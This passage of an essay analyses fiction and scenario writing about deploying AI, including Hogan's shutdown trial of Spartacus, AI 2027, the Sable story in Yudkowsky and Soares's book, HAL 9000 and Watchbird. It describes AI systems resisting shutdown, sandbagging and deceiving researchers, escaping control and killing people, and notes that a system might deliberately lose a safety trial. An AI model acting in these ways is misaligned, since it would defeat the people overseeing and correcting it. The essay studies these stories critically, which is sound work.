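Spartacus would be easy to destroy at first because it does not know that it is vulnerable. The scientists want to see how its defences develop, so they have to teach it that it can be switched off. It cannot think about this while it is off, so they repeatedly switch parts of it off and on again until it starts to experiment with ways to stop the interruptions. On Earth, ordinary power cuts might teach a similar system the same lesson.

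Spartacus can also act on physical objects. In Baen Books' chapter on the preparations, engineer Fred Hayes shows the team a small machine tool, its supervising computer and a rack of repair drones, and invites them to stop the tool. Frank Wescott, a programmer who considers the project a waste of millions of dollars, has argued that a machine powered through a hand-operated switch cannot stop anyone from turning it off. Wescott tries pulling out components, throwing away a cable, removing the main motor and putting an axe through the data line, but the drones repair everything. He wins only by shutting down the supervising computer, and in a network the size of TITAN, another of its thousands of computers would take over.

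Dyer had argued for bringing Wescott along, saying that people who all think alike mostly reinforce one another's prejudices. Unlike Forbin, whose doubts others were free to ignore, Wescott is given an axe and permission to prove his point.

Spartacus depends on ten important processing centres. If people can shut these down, the rest of the system goes dormant while the station's basic services keep working. In another chapter from Baen Books, the planner Melvin Krantz briefs military officers on a contest that escalates in steps.

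| What people do | How Spartacus might respond | What its response would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a centre's power at points in the network | Reroute the power through other wiring | It treats the loss of one centre as a threat to the others |
| Open a hand-operated switch through which all the centre's power passes | Send drones to build a bypass | It has located the cause at a place outside itself |
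| Tear out the bypass | Keep people and their drones away from that place | It can anticipate a problem and prevent it |
| Cut all power to Spartacus and run life support from a separate plant | Stop them by some means nobody has foreseen | Adequate safeguards on Earth are impracticable |

If Spartacus only keeps repairing damage, the experiment ends there, because a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than drones can rebuild it. General Mark Linsay, who commands the garrison, explains that engineers could realistically build all four measures into TITAN. If people need any other measure, they have lost, and TITAN cannot go ahead.

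In case they lose, the planners have ships standing by to destroy the station's solar power receivers with missiles. The ships will fire automatically if they lose contact with Janus. The missiles in *WarGames* also fire when the computer goes silent, but the consequences of a false alarm are very different here, because Dyer reckons that a needless attack on the receivers would waste time and money but kill no one. If the ships fail as well, everyone evacuates.

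### What such a trial can establish

Linsay's rule has an advantage over every decision in the government stories, because the planners say in advance which result would make them stop. The risk of losing control of TITAN is *d* × *s*, where *d* is the chance that it develops a drive to survive and *s* is the chance that people could not stop it if it did. If *d* is 10 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent. Dyer builds the drive in, so his experiment tests only *s* and cannot show whether TITAN would ever turn against anyone.

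A defeat would still be informative, because it would show that a system of this kind can defeat safeguards its makers trusted, and nobody would have a measurement of *d* to weigh against that result. A victory would be harder to interpret. If trials like this one were independent and equally difficult, one victory would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of losing as high as 95 per cent. Ten victories in a row would lower that upper limit only to about 26 per cent. The scientists would also learn from how far Spartacus got, since a system that never got beyond rewiring itself would be more reassuring than one that lost at the last switch.

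Janus also differs from the Earth in ways that favour the people. The garrison consists of soldiers who expect a fight, and Dyer says the station will be full of overrides that Spartacus does not know about. A network that had run the Earth for decades would have had time to find them. Janus has a separate power plant, so switching Spartacus off does not kill the inhabitants, and a victory there would support expanding TITAN only if somebody first built the equivalent on Earth. The people on Janus have also come to switch the machine off, whereas officials on Earth would have to recognise that something was wrong and then agree to stop a network that supplies everyone's needs. A Daily Kos blogger notes that life under Spartacus is rather pleasant before the provocations begin.

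The trial is harsher than real life in one respect, since nobody plans to torment TITAN. Dyer may be creating the enemy he wants to study. He does not raise the opposite danger with Hoestler, which is that a system could work out that it was in a trial and lose on purpose. The planners would then approve its successor.

In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Krantz has put much effort into preparing for an attack by the machine Spartacus, yet he becomes irritated when a colonel asks what happens if one comes. He thinks there is only a remote chance that Spartacus will even think of people as adversaries. A LibraryThing reviewer finds the planners far too conservative in their expectations and asks whether they have read any science fiction. People die as the contest escalates. Linsay's last assault fails to settle it, and the garrison is preparing to set off a nuclear bomb when Spartacus comes to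 see humans as fellow intelligences. By the general's own rule, needing the bomb means that the humans have lost. As in *WarGames*, they survive because the machine's attitude changes, a change the trial was never designed to measure.

Another reader on LibraryThing finds it unrealistic that Dyer wins over the Pentagon and the White House by careful argument, and thinks a real proposal would have met a couple of hundred more obstacles. In the novel, Hoestler endorses the idea within the hour, and it reaches Washington by lunchtime. A real firm would probably object that such a trial takes time, costs a great deal and may end with an order not to sell the product.

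### Founders who wreck their own launch

"Exit Event" (2019), written and directed by Alec Berg, is the final episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*. After six seasons of struggle, the small company Pied Piper has a hundred-million-dollar deal for AT&T to use PiperNet, Pied Piper's decentralised internet. Monica, a colleague, gives the chief executive, Richard Hendricks, a framed picture of a text conversation between them. No one has planned a trial of PiperNet, but Richard notices that something has corrected the punctuation in one of his messages, which should have been impossible because the messages were encrypted.

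Richard spends the night tracing the correction and finds that the AI that compresses PiperNet's data has become good enough to get through advanced encryption. That would put private messages at risk, along with the banks, hospitals and power companies that rely on encryption. The ability is an unintended side effect of the system getting better at compression, and the founders discovered it because one of them looked closely at a gift.

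The engineer Gilfoyle argues that they have to sabotage PiperNet at its launch. Cancelling would be simpler, but it would leave a valuable idea for the next company to try, whereas a public failure would make the idea look worthless. Race pressure usually pushes companies to release a system, but here it leads the founders to make theirs fail. Richard agrees reluctantly. Dinesh, another engineer, asks to be left out because he expects to give in to his pride. Characters in these stories rarely identify their own motives as a hazard and remove themselves from the decision.

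The plan almost fails because an employee called Gabe, who doesn't know about it, finds the faulty code and restores the working version. He has no way of telling this fault from the ordinary mistakes that a company's checks are meant to catch. Dinesh has to run up the stairs of a San Francisco skyscraper to load the faulty code again. The network then draws thousands of rats into the streets of American cities, and Richard closes the company in apparent disgrace.

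Ten years later, in the episode's mock documentary, Richard teaches the ethics of technology at Stanford and cannot find the drive that holds the last copy of his program. The founders had stopped the release and destroyed the program's reputation, but they had kept the means of making it.

The episode leaves out most of what would make such a choice hard in a larger firm. Four or five friends know the secret, trust one another, and do not have to persuade a board. Money also has surprisingly little influence on the decision. The founders give up a fortune in one conversation, and a longer debate would leave the episode no time for its plot about rats.

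### Owners who could undo it and don't

Jesse Armstrong's television film *Mountainhead* (2025) begins after Venis Parish, known as Ven, the richest man in the world, has rushed out new AI features on his social network, Traam. People are using them to produce and spread convincing false material that sets off violence in country after country. Ven is spending the weekend at a mountain house in Utah with three friends: Randall, an older investor; Jeff, who owns an AI company; and Hugo, the host, who is unhappy that he has only 521 million dollars.

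Here Ven could reverse the deployment by withdrawing the features, and the President of the United States calls to press him to withdraw or limit them. He refuses because withdrawing them would mean admitting responsibility. He would rather buy Jeff's company, whose software can tell true material from false. Jeff comes closest to objecting of anyone in the house, but he doesn't want to sell, because his software becomes more valuable as the violence gets worse. Over the weekend his fortune overtakes Randall's. This matters a good deal to the men, who write their net worth on their chests in lipstick.

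Randall, who has incurable cancer, wants Traam to keep growing because he privately hopes that Ven's technology will let him outlive his body. When Jeff suggests in confidence that they take the company from Ven and work with the government on safeguards, Randall tells the others. The three of them have begun to talk about using the chaos to take over the world's governments, and they try to kill Jeff. They barricade him in a sauna with petrol ready, and he escapes by agreeing to hand over his company. By breakfast they have lost interest in taking over governments.

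The satire is broad, and a film in which billionaires attempt murder is poor evidence of how company directors behave. But Ven also has to choose between withdrawing a harmful product and buying a remedy that lets him keep it on the market. A much better man might also choose the remedy, because it is quicker to announce, implies no fault and preserves the income. Even in the film it might not work, since Jeff tells Ven that he expects Traam to fail with or without the software.

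### Forecasts written as stories

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario fiction about a company's decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It is written as a history of the next few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to speed up work on the next one. Chinese spies steal one of the systems, and a Chinese company follows close behind.

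By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its many copies work so fast that about a year passes for them every week. The company's safety researchers suspect that it is deceiving them. When they add random noise to its processing, it does better at some safety work, as though it had been holding back. Readings of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deceiving people and taking control. The evidence is circumstantial, but someone leaks a memo about it to the press, and in the uproar the government puts officials on an oversight committee with the company's leaders.

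The committee has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and slowing down while the Chinese are perhaps two months behind. The scenario has an ending for each choice. If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the government comes to depend on the successor, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everybody with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, researchers isolate Agent-4, catch it lying and shut it down. They build weaker systems whose reasoning people can follow, and then stronger ones. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

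Whether the committee should slow down depends on how likely the Chinese are to overtake and how dangerous each side's system would be. Suppose its members think that racing on carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a careful American system 10 per cent, and a hurried Chinese system 60 per cent. If slowing down gives the Chinese an even chance of overtaking, the chance of disaster is 35 per cent, halfway between 10 and 60. On these numbers, slowing down is better unless the Chinese are more than 80 per cent likely to overtake. The argument for racing is persuasive only to people who think their own hurried system is much safer than the rival's, or who care so much about who wins that they will accept a greater risk of everybody losing. The argument is weaker still if the rival would also slow down.

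Kokotajlo and his colleagues present the scenario as a forecast. They say they aimed for accuracy and do not recommend either ending. They extrapolated trends in computing and AI performance, ran about twenty-five tabletop exercises in which people played the governments and companies, and asked more than a hundred people for comments. They first wrote the disastrous ending, which they found the most plausible continuation, and then wrote a more hopeful one that branches from the committee's decision. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios, which is a sensible response to the objection that a single story hides the alternatives.

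Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of the industry's promises, called the scenario a work of fiction and objected that it relied on a long chain of uncertain events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful systems would take decades to change the world, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecasting model behind the dates. He found that one of its curves bent upward so steeply that the model predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the group later built a new model.

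When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo had already moved his own median, the year by which he thought the outcome as likely as not, to 2028, later than the date in the title. By the end of 2025, the group expected AI to take over programming completely around 2030 or somewhat later, instead of in 2027. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. In the spring of 2026, they moved their dates earlier again, reversing part of the delay.

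This record is more than any novelist offers, and it lets readers correct the scenario's dates. It gives little support to the committee scene, because trend lines can't show how ten frightened people would vote, and the scenario has them vote both ways. That scene is based on exercises and the writers' judgement, so readers have to assess it as they would Muffley's war room.

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, contains a long story about Sable, an AI system made by a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form its makers cannot easily read, and during the night it begins to make plans of its own. Galvanic then puts it to work for customers. Sable gets a copy of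 itself out of the company's control and acquires money and helpers. It releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment, and by the end of the story all humans are dead.

In Sable's story, no group like the oversight committee meets before the damage begins. The decisive step is a long computation that the staff regard as routine. Many companies would not call it a deployment, but it counts as one under the definition used for these stories because somebody chose to switch the system on. Even a reader who rejects the rest of the story can learn from this point, since a firm that reserves its checks for public release has none in place on the night of the experiment.

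Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident in their plot as a forecast than Kokotajlo's group is in theirs, and much more confident in the ending. They do not expect events to follow Sable's path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves it will make. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's old warning, because the argument in the rest of the book has to support the conclusion and the story only helps the reader picture it. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the danger in it depends on a sudden leap in ability, which leaves people no chance to learn from weaker systems that fail in smaller ways. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument doesn't need the leap. Sable's story does need it, however, and a reader persuaded mainly by that story is relying on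 a part of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend as a forecast.

### OpenAI on film

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, written by Simon Rich, uses the names of real people. It does not open in American cinemas until 25 December 2026, so public knowledge of the plot comes mostly from critics who saw it at festivals. This account follows The Daily Beast's review, *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, written after the premiere at the New York Film Festival.

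The film's hero is Ilya Sutskever, a young mathematician who arrives in 2003 at the office of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sutskever is convinced that machines will match human intelligence in his lifetime and bring great advances in science and medicine. His obstacle is scale, since better systems need more data and therefore more money. Despite Hinton's reservations, he joins Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whom he wins over with a speech at a dinner. Their company is a non-profit, which is supposed to keep it true to its mission. Musk later leaves because progress is slow and competitors may succeed first.

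Altman flatters and reassures Sutskever while gathering power, making money from ChatGPT and ignoring warning signs, some of them connected with a Microsoft deal. By the time Sutskever understands this, he has only "dire options" left, according to The Daily Beast. He persuades the board to dismiss Altman for deceptive and dangerous practices and replace him with Mira Murati. Sutskever is the last person to see that Altman will return. Altman is soon back, as he was within days of his real dismissal in November 2023.

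The decision in this plot happens gradually. Sutskever agrees to raise money, then to work with Altman, then to a product and a partner, and each step makes the next harder to refuse. He is responsible for much of what he comes to oppose, and the reviewer finds him pitiable when he has to face this. Unlike Forbin, he has a vote on the board and a majority that will follow him, but this power proves insufficient. The reviewer blames greed and ego, and finds the film's condemnation of its technologists too familiar to enlighten many viewers. An explanation more useful to anyone designing a board would have to include the staff, investors and partners who can make a dismissal impossible to sustain.

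Andrew Garfield plays Altman as a manipulative liar who becomes less human as his power grows. This portrayal is not evidence about the real Altman, because a screenwriter can prove any board's fears right by writing the villain to match them.

Amazon MGM Studios planned to distribute the film, which cost about $40 million, and reports in 2026 gave early 2027 as the target for its release. In June 2026 the studio dropped the nearly finished film, soon after Amazon made a $50 billion deal with OpenAI. The studio gave no reason. *The New York Times* reported that Guadagnino was shocked, because Amazon had supported the film until then. The producers showed it to other distributors, including Netflix, A24, Focus Features and a Warner Bros. label, which all passed. Mubi was a contender for a time, but Neon bought the worldwide rights at the end of June.

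Amazon's motive can only be inferred, because no testimony or documents from inside the company have come out. *Variety* suggested that the unsympathetic portraits of Altman and Musk might have been a reason. The Daily Beast said in a headline that a billionaire tried to kill the film, but its review said only that it is "easy to assume" the decision had nothing to do with quality. The timing and Amazon's earlier support fit that assumption. However, several distributors that had not just signed such a deal also turned the film down, so perhaps it was hard to sell, though they may have had their own reasons for not offending the industry.

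### How the company stories differ from the government ones

The President in *Colossus* and McKittrick in *WarGames* argued that people are too slow or too unreliable to be left in charge. Hardly anyone in the company stories needs that argument, because Richard, Ven and Altman are selling something customers want. Money and race pressure strengthen each other, since a firm that falls behind loses the investors who would have paid for it to catch up. *AI 2027* is the only company story in which speed is again a source of pressure. Its machines do a year of work in a week, which leaves the committee little time to deliberate. This pressure comes from the company's own product, whereas McKittrick could cite enemy missiles.

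In most of these stories the system is released gradually, which can make the risk look smaller to the person approving it. A board that would never accept an 18 per cent chance of disaster may still approve ten releases in turn, each with a 2 per cent chance. Together they carry about the same risk, but nobody proposes all ten at once. Gradual release also gives warnings that the builders of Colossus denied themselves. The Moon crew's accident, Richard's corrected punctuation and the noise test on Agent-4 all come while people can still act. But only the people in Hogan's novel agree beforehand which warning would be enough to make them stop.

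The objectors are insiders with more means of resistance than General Beringer had. They can alter the code, leak a memo or dismiss the chief executive. Each of these also depends on colleagues. Gabe repairs the code, the leak only leads to a committee, and the board cannot make the dismissal last. Outside overseers play a smaller part. The American president in *Mountainhead* telephones Ven, who turns him down, and the film gives no reason why a government that is watching other states collapse would do nothing more. Writers have a reason to leave out courts, regulators and insurers, which would slow these plots considerably, so their absence is weak evidence that real companies escape them.

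## How the stories judge the people in charge

Forbin had doubts about Colossus but no power to stop it. Other overseers in fiction could have refused, delayed or spoken up, and writers judge them by what they did instead.

### The manufacturer who doubts and signs

In Robert Sheckley's 1953 short story *Watchbird*, seven manufacturers wait for the American government to approve a flying machine that prevents murder. It detects the brain waves and glandular changes of someone about to kill, and knocks him down with an electric shock. Some murderers show no such signs, so the machines can also learn new ways to recognise murder and pass them on to one another. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, objects that a machine should not make decisions that belong to people. The government's representative replies that, by Gelsen's own testimony, watchbirds without learning circuits would stop only about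 70 per cent of murders, and that holding the machines back on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the victims. Gelsen unhappily agrees and starts production.

Violent crime falls by half, then by half again, and Gelsen is ready to admit that he was wrong. But the designers defined murder as violence by one living organism that stops another from functioning, and nobody specified which organisms count. The watchbirds knock out a slaughterhouse worker and stop an execution. One gives an old man a mild shock to stop him from killing a fly, and the shock kills him. When a manufacturer starts switching his watchbirds off, the rest begin to treat themselves as living organisms too and stop coming in for repairs. Soon they prevent people from fishing, harvesting or ploughing, and famine begins.

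Gelsen's objection was right but too vague to act on. In a country with ten thousand murders a year, watchbirds that couldn't learn would prevent seven thousand, and the ability to learn would prevent at most three thousand more. He could have proposed starting with the simpler model or adding a radio signal that would ground every machine. He complains to his engineer, Macintyre, that no one is monitoring the watchbirds, but he never raises this more precise objection with the government. When he hears about the slaughterhouse worker, he suggests that the meat packers mechanise.

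The government then orders the manufacturers to build Hawks, faster machines that hunt watchbirds and also learn without supervision. Gelsen would rather let the watchbirds wear out. The representative calls this ridiculous, with some reason, since it would take six months to a year with almost no food coming in. He adds that refusing would be treason, and Gelsen gives way again. The story ends with a Hawk discovering that there are other living things to kill.

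By then, one firm's president has announced that the watchbirds were a government project and that the government must accept responsibility. Gelsen forwards his lawsuits to Washington. He tells Macintyre that he does not hold him responsible: "It's me. It's everyone." In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued against the usual solutions of blaming the most senior person or the group as a whole. He proposed asking instead whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) added that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to do anything about the problem.

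By Thompson's test, Gelsen is more responsible than "everyone". He supplied one of the country's seven regions and saw a danger, and nobody threatened him until the second meeting. Macintyre had worked on the original watchbird and called the design foolproof, but he should have asked what counted as a living organism.

The manufacturers' better defence is that nobody could have predicted the fly. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) explained how this might excuse everybody. Normally a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control its behaviour. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves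 an executive waiting for half an hour. He thinks nobody can justly be blamed, because people are responsible only for what they can control. The philosopher John Danaher called the paper an obscure article in an obscure journal, but researchers were debating it widely by the time The Irish Times (2023) interviewed Matthias.

Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, and selling a lift is a decision to deploy it. Gelsen could foresee that unmonitored machines would act on definitions nobody had checked, even if he could not have foreseen the fly. Matthias also points out that a manufacturer may have no safer system to sell, but Gelsen had the model without learning circuits.

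### Crews who follow the procedure

In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), which Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, a bomber crew does everything it was trained to do. A computer fault sends six American bombers what looks like a valid order to attack Moscow, and their commander, Colonel Grady, obeys. He has been trained to ignore any recall by voice, because an enemy could imitate anyone, so he dismisses the President's orders and his wife's pleading as Soviet tricks. He flies in low to do the most damage, knowing the explosion will kill his crew, and destroys the city.

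In *Fail-Safe*, the President offers to destroy New York to prevent full Soviet retaliation for the bombing of Moscow. He gives the order to General Black, an old friend whose family is in the city. Black drops the bomb and then kills himself.

Both men obey, but only Grady can plead ignorance. Black might say that he had no choice, but Thompson observes that officials who say this usually mean they did not choose their options, and that they remain responsible for deciding between them. If the President has judged the Soviets correctly, Black's choice is between destroying one city and risking a war that would destroy hundreds. He cannot check that judgement in the time available.

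News reports of such a disaster might well have blamed Grady. Madeleine Clare Elish described how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Yet a clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing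 trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Grady acts on false information from a system that other people designed, and Lumet's film does not blame him. A congressman visiting the bombers' headquarters asks who is responsible for the machines, and an engineer tells him that no one is. Near the end, the Soviet premier suggests that no human being is to blame. The President answers that both of them are, because they let their machines get out of hand. Thompson objects to people who "take responsibility" without suffering consequences, but this president orders the bombing of New York while his wife is there. He still does not mention whoever approved a recall procedure that could fail in this way.

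The film closes with a notice giving the Defense Department's position that rigidly enforced safeguards make such an accident impossible. In the plot, the accident is irreversible largely because of the safeguards against a false recall.

### Officials who keep a secret

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's *2001* (1968), kills four astronauts. This is far from catastrophic harm, but the killings are relevant because of how Clarke's sequel novel, *2010* (1982), explains them.

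HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, discovers that a secret order conflicted with HAL's basic purpose, which was to process information without distortion or concealment. For reasons of national security, officials had told HAL to hide from the two astronauts who were awake that the voyage was really meant to investigate alien intelligence. HAL began to malfunction. When the two men discussed disconnecting it, killing the crew would let HAL complete the mission without having to deceive anyone.

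In the original film, *2001*, HAL attributes an apparent fault to "human error". Clarke's explanation makes this arrogant-sounding line a fair description of the whole disaster. HAL takes the blame for officials, the reverse of Three Mile Island, where the operators were blamed for a badly designed system. Chandra doesn't learn what the officials told HAL to do until nine years later.

Peter Hyams's film of *2010* (1984) gives an excuse to Heywood Floyd, the official responsible for the mission, who insists that he did not know about HAL's orders. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. He holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the exact disaster. Hardly anyone would have predicted murder, but Chandra, HAL's designer, could have told the officials that HAL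 was not built to lie. They may have had good reasons to keep the mission secret from the public, but they also kept the order from Chandra, the person most likely to object.

### The engineer who destroys his work

Miles Dyson in *Terminator 2* has stopped asking where Cyberdyne got the broken chip that inspired its processor. When a colleague wonders about it, Dyson says that he asked once and his superiors told him not to. He learns the answer after Sarah Connor comes to his house to murder him, wounds him and cannot go through with it. The Terminator then tells him about the war his work will cause. Dyson protests, fairly, that they are judging him for things he has not done yet, but that same night he takes them to his laboratory to destroy everything. Police shoot him there, and he holds a weight over the detonator as he dies, long enough for the others to get out.

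Dyson's decision to destroy his research is admirable, but a real engineer would find it hard to follow his example because he has a witness from the future. The engineer might have to act on a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe while colleagues disagree. In *Terminator 3*, the military builds Skynet anyway, so Dyson only delayed it. This does not prove that destroying research is futile, since the sequel's plot required Skynet, but it does raise the practical question of who else could rebuild what he destroyed, which Dyson had no time to consider.

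### The designer who limits his own machine

In Jonathan Nolan's television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch designs the Machine after the attacks of September 2001 to search the American government's surveillance data for signs of terrorism. He limits it from the start. Officials cannot search the data through it and receive only the Social Security number of someone who will be involved, as attacker or victim. Investigators have to find out the rest. Finch also makes the Machine erase its memory every night to stop it from developing plans of its own, after earlier versions deceived him and one tried to kill him.

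These limits leave some people unprotected. The Machine also detects ordinary murders, but Finch at first lets it discard them as outside its purpose. His partner, Nathan Ingram, objects and secretly builds a way to receive the discarded numbers, but Finch shuts it down. Government agents then kill Ingram to keep the Machine secret, and Finch finds that Ingram was among the people the Machine was discarding.

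John Greer, the main backer of a rival system called Samaritan, rejects such limits and thinks people are unfit to govern themselves. His company, which controls Samaritan, secretly directs a violent anti-surveillance group and stages a bombing for which the group takes the blame. Frightened officials then give Samaritan the surveillance data it needs. Like the chairman in *Terminator 3*, they are responding to an emergency that the system or its backers created. The officials believe they are getting a tool, but when Samaritan asks Greer for orders, he asks it to give him orders instead.

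Before Samaritan goes into service, the Machine gives Finch the number of a congressman whose help Greer needs. Finch realises that the Machine wants the man dead, and he refuses to have him killed. Many people later die under Samaritan, including friends of Finch. Killing the congressman might have prevented these deaths, but the Machine could have been wrong, and Greer could have found another congressman. A system that orders assassinations based on its own forecasts would also have been close to what Finch was trying to prevent. In the final season, he abandons much of his caution and releases a virus against Samaritan, knowing that it will also destroy the Machine and damage computers around the world.

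### "Someone worse would do it"

Overseers who take part in something they distrust often say that somebody else would do it if they refused. Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who would have taken their place, so nobody is responsible. Each of the seven watchbird manufacturers could say that the other six would have supplied his region, and by that reasoning none of them helped to cause the famine. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same thing.

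The defence that someone *worse* would do it is stronger, because the person who stays can claim to reduce the harm. David Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tested this claim on two lawyers who served the Nazi government. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people they would persecute. He said a party zealot would have replaced him. Luban is not sure of this, since Lösener's superior was partly on his side, and Lösener says little about the rest of his ten years in the job. Helmuth James von Moltke advised the armed forces on international law and spent his working days trying to prevent war crimes, once alone against twenty-five others.

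The philosopher Hannah Arendt held that staying in such a government meant supporting it, and that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. Luban thinks this is too simple, because both men saved lives and neither lost his principles. But he thinks an official should stay only if he keeps trying to do some good or prevent some harm, and has allies, or at least silent sympathisers, who give him room to act. Without them, he should leave, because he is taking part in an evil he cannot reduce.

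Gelsen fails both conditions. He objects once, relaxes when production is running smoothly, and has no allies at either meeting. Luban also cites the "effectiveness trap" described by James C. Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War. Officials in this trap keep quiet to preserve their influence for a more important issue, and may never speak up. Gelsen has more excuse than Lösener at the start, because he is weighing a possible harm against thousands of likely murders, while in Lösener's case the persecution of the Jews was already under way. But Gelsen has much less excuse once the complaints begin to arrive.

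### Whether to resign

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an unsatisfactory organisation *exit* and speaking up to improve it *voice*. Exit can weaken voice, because the members who leave may be the ones who would have complained most effectively. Suppose a board votes four to three against releasing a system. If one of the four resigns and a supporter of release takes the seat, the next vote is four to three in favour. In *WarGames*, Falken's departure left NORAD without the person who knew what its computer had failed to learn.

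But a public resignation is also a form of voice. Outsiders who can't judge a technical dispute can still see that someone thought it serious enough to give up a well-paid job. Others may follow, although Luban found no sign that Lösener's or Moltke's resignation would have had this effect. The possibility of exit also strengthens people who stay, because someone who will never leave is easy to overrule. Hirschman remarked that American officials were extremely reluctant to resign in protest, which suggests that too few resignations may be a bigger problem than too many, at least in government.

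Gelsen tells Macintyre that he has been thinking of leaving the watchbird business, but he stays. If he had left, the project would have lost its only internal critic, but nobody was listening to him. Resignation removes the last check on a decision only if the person leaving had some power to stop or change it.

### When secret sabotage is defensible

Dyson, Finch and the founders in *Silicon Valley* all turn to sabotage. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be enormous and imminent, and open objection would fail or alert someone who would release or copy the system. An overseer who obeys the rules in that situation may do nothing wrong but still fails to prevent the disaster.

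Saboteurs can be wrong, and secrecy prevents anyone from correcting them. Suppose ten engineers could each disable a safe and useful system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is catastrophic. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A saboteur may also repeat the error of the people who built Colossus by making an unchecked, irreversible choice for everyone.

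An overseer needs strong evidence, preferably checked by someone else, and good reason to think that open objection would be useless. The damage should be repairable if he is mistaken, and he should be ready to answer for what he did. An engineer who delays a launch for a week and gives his evidence to an inspector leaves others able to overrule him. Dyson has excellent evidence and gives the police time to escape, but he consults none of his colleagues. The *Silicon Valley* founders examine their evidence together, but they hide what they did for years. Finch's virus is the hardest to defend because it harms people who had no part in the conflict, although by then Samaritan has left him almost no other option.

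### Lone heroes and committees

These stories can be criticised for overrating individual conscience and neglecting committees, law and routine. In "Watchbird", no court or independent inspector examines the machines before they do damage, and lawsuits come only afterwards. Finch and his few friends fight Samaritan from hiding. Luban argues that resistance inside an organisation requires allies, which also counts against the idea that one good person is enough.

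To solve the problem of many hands, Thompson wants organisations to appoint named overseers who watch for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect their duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many other people contributed to the disaster. They must be independent but also know the organisation well, and Thompson admits that such knowledge often comes from friends inside it. His remedy would be hard to film. The conflict between independence and inside knowledge could make a good novel, but none of the five overseers' stories is about it.

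The charge is partly unfair, because most of these heroes achieve little alone. The other manufacturers ignore Gelsen, and Dyson only postpones the war. Lumet's *Fail-Safe* even shows a routine procedure working. Early on, radar picks up an unknown aircraft, fighters take off to intercept it, and the intruder turns out to be an airliner. This happens about six times a month, so the procedure presumably ends safely some seventy times a year, though the rest of the film is about the failure.

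Real inquiries can have the opposite weakness. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it had serious drawbacks, because an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. Sheckley had to include individual responsibility because his plot needed a manufacturer who saw the danger and agreed anyway.

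## Counts of how fiction as a whole portrays AI and its makers

Several groups have surveyed hundreds of stories about AI, rather than a few famous ones like *Colossus* and *WarGames*. None set out to study deployment decisions, but some of their figures relate to why characters want a machine, who builds it and how often the story ends in disaster.

### What people hope for

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them.

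The last pair fits most of the government stories. Cave and Dihal think that control links each hope to its fear, and here the link is easy to see, because a machine strong enough to defeat a government's enemies can also defeat the government. The hope for power explains why a president wants Colossus at all, but pressure from a race or an emergency would explain why he switches it on before anyone has tested it.

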